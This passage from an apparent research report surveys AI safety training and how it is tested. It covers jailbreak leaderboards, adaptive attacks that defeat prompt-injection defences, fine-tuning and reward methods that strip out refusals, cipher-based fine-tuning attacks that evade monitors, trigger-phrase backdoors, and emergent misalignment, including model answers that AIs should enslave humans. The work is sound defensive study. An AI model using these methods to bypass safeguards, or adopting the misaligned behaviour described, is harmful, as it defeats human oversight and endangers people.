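Taking out "cyber-related data" did not remove the model's ability to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. This is still compatible with Moonshot's stated aim, since matching an existing model does not extend the frontier.

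One plausible reason is that finding a flaw to exploit it uses many of the same skills as finding it to fix it, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. Another is that K3.1 Pro is, according to Kimi's launch post, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose pretraining text may not have gone through the same filter. Without an unfiltered K3.1 Pro to compare, nobody outside the company can tell how much the removal achieved. Virology knowledge may be easier to remove because fewer everyday tasks depend on it.

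### Adding text about well-behaved AI

The internet contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on this text might learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two partly on invented documents, about 1% of the training data, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

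The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered the situations in some of these questions, and the team held the others back to see whether the effect carried over. Before any further training, the models chose the bad option at these rates:

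| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the figures of 45% and 51% may partly reflect models that could hardly tell the options apart. They are weak evidence that stories about bad AI make models bad, especially since those stories had no effect on the held-back questions. The fall to 9% and 6% is much harder to dismiss.

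The improvement also survived later training, in which all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, which fits what O'Brien and colleagues suspect about attitudes.

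Developers could use this method without starting training again. Adding the good stories only in the last 1% or so of base training gave a rate of 15% after all later training, compared with 13% when the stories were included throughout. The method also lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but it was uneven. On one test of physical common sense, the score of the model trained on the stories throughout fell from 66% to 55%.

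None of this tests resistance to jailbreaks. Choosing the better of two written options is very different from resisting a user determined to get the worse one, and the models were too weak to run as agents. The results support using the method as a better starting point for later training, as Tice and colleagues recommend.

### Refusing later in the answer

Since ordinary training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, an obvious remedy is to train on the rest too. Qi and colleagues wrote training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Training on these made the chat model differ more from its base version later in the answer, and made it more resistant to supplied openings, automated searches and repeated sampling. Ackerman and Panickssery used the same idea of recovery after a bad start in their training against many-shot attacks.

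The order of the training examples also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the preference pairs in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppressed every token, up to position 128, in 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, staged training produced about three times as much total suppression. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale with staged training and 3.3 without it. The staged models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening words of an answer, presumably because they kept suppressing unsafe tokens after those words.

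Some of the missing depth may already be inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, its activations become increasingly distinct from those of a harmless one. The difference is hard to detect at the ordinary words of the answer, but it becomes clear if the software running the model inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. A company could therefore check an answer partway through without retraining the model. Someone running downloaded weights could leave the check out, so for an open-weight model the training itself has to affect behaviour further into the answer.

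### Reasoning about written rules

Another approach, deliberative alignment, teaches the model to think about its rules before it answers. Developers first train the model on examples in which it recalls the relevant written rule, works out how the rule applies to the request, and then replies. They then reward answers that follow the rules. The model learns the rules themselves, so developers don't have to put them in the prompt.

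This should help with mismatched generalisation. If a model decodes a disguised request while reasoning, the plain version is in its context when it complies or refuses. Reasoning adds text, which takes extra time and money. A user can also influence the reasoning through the prompt, for example by giving a false reason why a rule does not apply. An attacker who controls the start of the answer may be able to skip the reasoning altogether.

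Tice and colleagues list deliberative alignment among the methods now common at leading laboratories, but they did not use it in their own later training. It is still unknown whether training on text about well-behaved AI would add anything to a model that already reasons about its rules.

### Training a character

Companies also train their assistants to have a general character, on the theory that a model with settled traits will cope better with situations that no rule covers. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method and tested how well the character held up. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

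For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as one about using gentle humour. A larger model answered prompts while following these statements, and preference training taught a smaller model to favour those answers over its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers trained it on these texts, hoping to fill in details that the statements left out.

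One experiment compared character training with two methods that need less compute. One described the character in a system prompt, and the other, called steering, pushed the model's activations towards the character as the model ran. Each model answered 500 prompts with an added instruction to stop role-playing and be its real self. A separate classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer. With system prompts, the models often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering held up well on two models but poorly on the third. Character training had the best average across the three models.

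Maiya and colleagues also started conversations with an answer from the original, untrained model and then asked the trained one to continue. The classifier's score (maximum 1) was between 0.86 and 0.95 with the full method, and between 0.66 and 0.84 without the self-written material. Training on that material therefore seems to help a model keep its character when a conversation starts out of character.

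These results are encouraging about manner, but they are weaker evidence of safety, because the tests did not measure whether the models gave in to harmful requests. A trained character may also withstand an instruction to be its real self fairly easily, because the training has changed what the model treats as its real self. A user who assigns a new role, as the person behind ChaosGPT did, is asking for something different. The method could also train a malicious character, so whether it produces good behaviour depends on who writes the statements.

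Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability for the well-meaning characters, though their figures are a little more mixed. With both the loving character and one devoted to human flourishing, the Qwen model lost about 7 points on a test of truthfulness and gained more than 10 on a test of common sense. A developer would want to check the abilities that matter for the product before adopting the method.

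### Comparing the methods

The methods work at different stages of training, so a developer can use several on one model. The table lists what each one removes and how the unwanted behaviour can return.

| Method | What it removes | What can bring the behaviour back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal and preference training | Willingness, mainly at the start of an answer | A supplied opening, a disguised request, erasing the refusal direction, further training |
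| Training on refusals later in the answer | Willingness, further into the answer | Attacks unlike the training examples, further training |
| Reasoning about written rules | Willingness, after the model has considered the request | False reasons in the prompt, an opening that skips the reasoning |
| Character training | Willingness, by changing the default character | Possibly a prompt that assigns a new role; training in a different character |
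| Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI | Willingness, before later training begins | Possibly hostile prompts, which nobody has yet tested against it |
| Filtering the pretraining text | Knowledge | Facts in the prompt or from a search tool, documents the filter missed, enough training on good data |
| Circuit breaking | The use of knowledge that may still be in the weights | Further training, even on harmless text |
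| Filtering with circuit breaking | Both the knowledge and the use of supplied facts | Further training together with supplied facts |

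## Testing whether the training holds against hostile prompts

After using any of these methods, a developer still has to find out whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests when a user is determined to get an answer. The usual test puts such requests in jailbreak prompts and measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer.

A jailbreak success rate can mean different things. Suppose a tester tries ten jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful requests, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 3%. But if a single jailbreak accounts for all 30 successes, an attacker who uses only that one will succeed on 30% of the requests. Two published rates are comparable only if they count the same thing.

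### Choosing the harmful requests

A request is useful in this kind of test only if the answer itself would be dangerous. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, give the example of someone who asks how to get a gun in order to shoot a crowd. That person can leave out the shooting and ask only how to get a gun, so refusing the first request protects nobody.

Timm and colleagues, testing models for FAR.AI, wrote 360 requests, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating any intent. The other half were less technical but made the harmful purpose obvious.

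Two outside specialists rated each technical request. They disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial or educational uses. A test full of such requests would count some reasonable answers as safety failures. As a check, the team also sent the requests without any jailbreak, and the models refused almost all of those about chemistry and explosives.

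A set of test requests also loses value once developers can train on it. For this reason, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps its test items private.

### Scoring the answers

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so testers usually have another language model judge them. A crude judge that looks for words of refusal can count an answer as a refusal because it includes an apology, even if it then gives the dangerous instructions. It can also count an answer as harmful when the model agrees to help but writes nothing useful.

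In the FAR.AI test, the judge gave each answer three scores. The first measured how fully the answer complied. The second measured whether it addressed the original request, since a jailbreak can distort a request so much that the model answers a different question. The third measured how much of the answer matched a checklist of harmful details. The jailbreak counted as successful only if the answer passed on all three.

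The team then labelled 600 answers by hand to find out how often the judge was wrong. The judge had counted 2.3% of the answers that people considered safe as successful attacks, and had missed 23.6% of the ones they considered harmful. A judge this strict rarely counts useless answers as successes, but it makes the models look safer than they are.

Testers also need harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones alone. The best harmless requests are close to the dangerous subject, such as a pharmacist's question about treating nerve agent exposure. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the Safety Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which uses harmful and harmless requests of the same type. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and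 gives the first share more weight. If the first share counted double, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67, while one that handled 90% of each kind correctly would score 90.

### Attackers who adapt

Testers also have to decide how skilled and well funded an attacker to simulate. The weakest attacker makes harmful requests directly, without trying to get around the model's training. In a safety report on seven leading models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared scores on standard benchmarks with scores under known jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 54%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 88% to 41%. The benchmarks also did not reliably predict how the models would rank under attack. Grok 4.1 Fast scored lowest of the five language models on the benchmarks but second highest under jailbreaks.

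A list of known jailbreaks is a harder test, but developers can read the list too. A model may resist everything on it and still fail against a new variation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much difference this makes by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates close to zero.

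Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. In each round, their automated attacks generated prompts, scored the system's responses, and used the most promising prompts to produce the next batch. One version used a language model to rewrite the best prompts, and another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better ones. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

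Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them try to keep a model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. Against another defence, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues found useful for blocking supplied facts, failed every time against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

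Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. A defence called MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, they probably come from instructions in something it has read. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about this check, and 95% of the time with full details of it. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design, because such secrets tend to get out.

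People were still the best attackers. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human contestants on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds of people tried and only one had to succeed in each scenario, but a real product also faces many attackers.

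Automated attacks can also make the judge less reliable. An attack rewarded for high scores may find text that the judge scores highly even though the model produced nothing harmful, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand.

Their attackers had some advantages that real ones may lack. The team deliberately gave them plenty of computing power, and some of the filters they attacked returned confidence scores that showed when an attack was getting closer. The results show that determined attackers can beat these defences, but not what resources that would take. A defence that survives such tests isn't proven secure, though its survival is stronger evidence the more effort went into the attacks.

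### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tried to measure the cost. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, including role-play, invented technical documents, false claims of authority and encoded text, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, and had an experienced tester put together 500 more from techniques that tend to work.

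The team tried every combination on eight requests in each area. If a combination succeeded on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in that area. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72, or three quarters.

The final tests took place in late June and July 2026, with these results:

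| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; above about $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; above about $14,000 if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok 4.5 in at least one area. The expert had not tailored them to any model, so an attacker who targeted Grok could probably do better.

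The figures of $58 and $278 are averages over all the jailbreaks found, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations in random order, drops unpromising ones early and stops at the first confirmed success. In the four areas where they found universal jailbreaks, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

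The $14,000 figure comes from a statistical rule for tests in which no attack succeeds. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations work. An attacker choosing at random should then expect to try more than 300 before one works. The team converted this kind of limit into dollars. The limit applies only to attackers drawing from the same pool of techniques, so someone with a new idea might spend far less.

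### What the leaderboard leaves open

FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. The technical report does not support this for biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

The judge may well have missed some universal biology jailbreaks on the newer models, because it missed a third of the harmful biology answers in the hand-labelled sample. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67% on average, too low to count as universal. The rate must have been lower for some jailbreaks, though, since the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal biology jailbreaks under the same rules.

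Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got a very different result in the same month. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns to obtain information about biological weapons, with success rates as high as 88%. Different requests, attacks or judges could explain the gap between the two studies. A buyer who saw only one of them would trust the safeguards too much or too little.

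The leaderboard also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so Timm and colleagues present it as a minimum standard. A model that passes may still fail against a patient human. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Davies reported that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every leading system it tested, although better safeguards had made them much harder to find.

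Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) also got past the safeguards of all four platforms they tried: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that they obtained plans for attacking the electrical grid and building an explosive. Each platform took less than 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). This is consistent with the clean results for Claude and GPT, because GAO ran its tests in the spring, before Fable 5 came out, and its investigators needed one usable plan from each platform, not a method that would work on 54 different requests.

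The biggest limitation for judging a model's training is that FAR.AI tested whole systems. It reached the models through their developers' own interfaces and recorded only whether a harmful answer came out. When none did, the model might have refused, or a filter might have blocked the prompt or the answer. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Fable 5's clean record is therefore good evidence about Anthropic's product, but weak evidence of how the same weights would behave without the safety classifiers.

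### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows what can happen when refusals have little behind them. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported in May that the model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried three simple attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
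| A public jailbreak that simulates an unrestricted test mode | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| A supplied opening to the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The quickest attack was also the most successful. Someone had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked unchanged on the new model. The researchers used DeepSeek's official interface, so any filters the company had in place also failed to stop the attack.

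FAR.AI later found the same weakness to supplied openings in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Blocking supplied openings would not stop the other two attacks, because they do not need any control over the model's answer.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. An attacker who switches to it from a well-defended model therefore loses less than a year of progress. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found a jailbroken copy useful for drafting the leaderboard's harmful requests and building the checklists for judging answers.

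### Results from late 2026

Gray Swan's tracker gives more recent figures. It tests models with jailbreaks that it collects through public contests, some in a single message and others spread over a conversation, and reports the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026 it added these results for new models:

| Model | Chemical weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, one attempt |
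|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a contest that Gray Swan held the same month, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because a model could have a low average rate if most of the attacks in the test are poor, even if one jailbreak works nearly every time.

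Gray Swan's headline rates also combine the model's refusals with the effect of any filters around it. Artificial Analysis, which launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the interface in front of it. The distinction matters to anyone who plans to change the filters. If a system stops 95 of 100 harmful requests and the model itself refused 90 of them, most of the protection comes from its training, but if a filter stopped 60, much of the protection could disappear when somebody runs the model without that filter.

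Even this breakdown can understate the training's effect, because a filter that checks prompts before the model receives them will stop some requests that the model would have refused anyway. To count all the requests the model would refuse, a tester has to run the same requests with the filter switched off, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed model.

The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether a model still refuses when common jailbreak techniques are used. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' interfaces and runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters. The results realistically reflect what an attacker would face in each case. They are less useful for comparing how well two companies train their models, because a closed model's score may partly reflect its developer's safety filters.

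### What a small failure rate means over many attempts

A 1.4% chance of failure sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success. The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%, so the chance of at least one success is about 51%. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 5.7%, that chance is about 95%. Even at 0.3%, the lowest rate in the November contest, it would be 14%.

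Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of success. At one extreme, 1.4% of the jailbreaks in a test might work every time and the rest never. Someone who picked one at random and repeated it 50 times would still have only a 1.4% chance of success. A company may also notice a string of suspicious prompts and close the account.

Attackers learn from their failures, so their fiftieth attempt is likely to be better than their first. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks worked this way. Once attackers find something that works, they can reuse it, and the average success rate no longer describes their chances.

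Contest data from Gray Swan suggests that attackers' chances of success are uneven. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, anyone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some of the people who never succeeded probably gave up after a few tries, but differences in skill and the reuse of good jailbreaks likely explain much of the remaining unevenness.

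The 51% is therefore best read as a warning about how quickly small rates add up. A company that wants a real estimate should give skilled testers a fixed amount of time and record how long they take to succeed and how many prompts they use.

### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

A jailbreak that gets an answer may still get a poor one, because a model that has to decode a disguised request, keep up a role and work around its own training may make more mistakes than usual. Researchers call this loss of capability the jailbreak tax. In an extreme case, Timm and colleagues found that stacking several encodings tended to produce prompts that models could not understand at all, so they allowed only one encoding per attack.

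If jailbreaking greatly reduced a model's ability, attack success rates would exaggerate the danger, because many of the harmful answers would be wrong. Timm and colleagues cite earlier work that found such losses, but also a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues that found the losses disappear as models become more capable. In the DeepSeek test, the jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

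A tester can measure the jailbreak tax by asking harmless questions with known answers, with and without the same jailbreak, and comparing the scores. The FAR.AI leaderboard does not yet do this. Its judge checks that an answer is specific and relevant, but not that it is correct, so some of the 385 jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 may have produced detailed instructions that would fail in practice. A non-expert would have trouble telling which ones.

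## Testing what further training removes

A company building an agent often trains a model further on examples of the job it wants done. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and can then use a privately trained copy, but doesn't receive its weights. In both cases the new training comes after the safety training and can undo some of it, so the original developer's published test results may no longer apply.

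### How little training it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this on two models of the time. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst score changed as follows:

| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B chat |
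|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience, with no harmful content | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The last two rows are more relevant to an honest company, because nobody designed those datasets to do harm. Resistance to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently fell further than resistance to other requests, so a serious loss in one area may not show in an average.

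Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against it. Researchers later found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, which helps explain why so few examples are enough to remove it.

Newer models have the same weakness. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports harmfulness scores close to 100% for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 after fine-tuning that combined harmful data with jailbreaks.

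In February 2026, Microsoft reported that a reinforcement learning method commonly used to make models better behaved can remove their safety training if the reward favours carrying out harmful requests. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in *GRP-Obliteration* and found that training on one fairly mild prompt was enough. The attack success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 13% to 93% on a benchmark covering 44 kinds of harmful request, and from 0% to 46% on a second benchmark.

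Somebody has to choose such a reward deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence about accidents. But it does show how easily a company could miss the damage. GPT-OSS-20B lost 10 points on a test of following instructions, while its scores on five other ability tests rose or barely changed.

### Damage that refusal tests miss

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent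 misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns the bad intent that the examples imply, as well as the bad code.

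These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that retested only refusals could have missed the change. The effect was also stronger when the answer had to be in a format like the training data's. An agent may be trained mostly on tool calls in a fixed format, in which case a test in plain chat could understate the problem.

Eight questions are a small sample, and Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict practical harm. They also cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. A few careless examples in a large, otherwise clean dataset may therefore not cause it.

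### Training an agent on harmless tasks

The most relevant evidence for agent builders comes from Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three open models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing, and separately on demonstrations of solving tasks by writing code. They also fine-tuned two closed models on the coding data. They then gave each agent harmful tasks from WebDojo, their own test of web agents, or RedCode-Exec, a test of coding agents.

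| Agent | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 24% to 62% | 32% to 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27% to 54% | 3% to 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14% to 57% | 3% to 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43% to 66% | 15% to 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63% to 72% | 14% to 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58% to 86% | 6% to 3% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 30% to 42% | 40% to 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50% to 78% | 20% to 3% |

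Every agent completed more harmful tasks after the training, but not always because it refused less. The training also made the agents more competent. On a set of harmless web tasks, Llama's success rate rose from 2% to 22%. Before training, the Qwen web agent refused 2 of the 63 harmful tasks and completed 9, failing at most of those it tried. After training, it refused 8 and completed 36.

The Llama web agent completed more harmful tasks after training both because it became more competent and because it refused less often. It completed 15 harmful tasks before training and 39 afterwards, while its refusals fell from 20 to 5. After training, it completed about two thirds of the tasks it did not refuse. At that rate, it would have completed about 29 if it had still refused 20. By this rough estimate, greater competence accounts for 14 of the 24 additional completions and fewer refusals for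 the other 10.

Hahm and colleagues then tried to restore the refusals without retraining by supplying the start of the agent's answer. When they made every answer start with "I can't", the Llama web agent refused all the harmful tasks, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%.

A better method, PING, has a language model propose openings and keeps those that preserve both refusals and useful work. It raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for coding agents, while success on harmless tasks fell by about 2 points. With PING, the Llama web agent refused 79% of harmful tasks, but the Llama coding agent refused only 36%. Adding WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 39%.

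The trained agents' activations still reflected the harmful parts of a request, which helps explain why a few words could restore refusals. An operator can therefore use the same weakness that attackers exploit when they supply a harmful opening. However, the researchers chose the web openings using a few tasks from the same benchmark and did not test them against attackers trying to get around them.

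### Screening data in a fine-tuning service

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has more control than one that publishes its weights. It can inspect the training data, add its own examples, test the new model before the customer can use it, and filter the model's answers afterwards.

Simple screening of training data catches little. Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful training examples through three moderation tools, which flagged between 4% and 17% of the instructions and between 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples. But none of the four flagged the examples of total obedience, which did almost as much damage.

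In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that a better screen would not solve this if it judged one example at a time. Providers allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify it, and a model can word its answer in several normal ways. Fine-tuning can turn the choice of wording into a code. Each example is then an ordinary request with an ordinary answer, and the harmful information lies in the pattern across many examples. A screen that blocked these examples would also block normal use.

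The researchers tested two versions of this attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using multiple-choice questions about making explosives. With both versions, the model answered 98% of the held-out questions correctly. When they added monitors that checked each exchange for policy violations and suspicious behaviour, the scores were still 97% and 82%.

This shows the limit of judging examples one at a time, but the practical danger is smaller than the scores suggest. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so spelling out a page of instructions this way would take a great many queries. The researchers describe an extension to free text but did not test it, and they do not consider this the most practical attack available.

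An auditor can examine the whole dataset. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could look for patterns in the data, then question both versions of the model in the style of the training examples. In one case, it learned a cipher from the examples, asked a harmful question in that cipher, and decoded the answer.

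The auditor was tested 20 times on each of eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tunes. It caught 56% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. An auditor that could only run a standard set of harmful requests caught 19%. The false alarm rate is imprecise because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes. Even if the rate is right, people would have to review what the auditor flags. If a service handled 10,000 jobs and 10 were malicious, the auditor would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 harmless jobs.

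Egler and colleagues did not test their auditor on the attack that Davies and colleagues designed, so their result does not show that auditing would catch it. Their auditor did worst on data that a misaligned model had generated. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned one, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A company that uses one model to write training data for another should therefore check the first model's behaviour as well as the text it produces.

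### Mixing in safety examples

A company can add harmful requests paired with refusals to its own training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of these pairs to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers was 22%, compared with 32% without them. Adding 1,000 also gave 22%, still four times the model's rate before this training. The method helped more against hostile data, where adding 100 pairs to 100 harmful examples gave a rate of 23%, compared with 92% without them.

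A mixture of this kind can also hide damage. The researchers trained a model on refusals together with harmful examples that contained a trigger phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63% of requests that included the trigger but only 4% of those without it, so it would have passed an ordinary retest.

### Training weights to resist tampering

Developers cannot force people who download a model's weights to screen their training data or add refusals to it, so they have tried to make the weights themselves resist retraining. One method, TAR, simulates hostile fine-tuning during safety training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that learning harmful behaviour also ruins the model's general ability.

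Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past both SEAM and TAR without any fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, erasing the refusal direction raised attack success against SEAM from 2% or less to between 73% and 96% on three benchmarks. Success against TAR was lower, at 26% to 62%. These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, but ten well-chosen variants kept about 85% of the effect.

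Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, *TamperBench*, on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, searched for the most damaging settings, and discarded results in which the model lost more than 10% of its general ability. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

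Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has held up longer under further training than these defences, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars. It also reports that gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have published results from hostile fine-tuning tests run before release. Anyone choosing another open-weight model will probably have to run such tests themselves.

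### What to retest after every fine-tune

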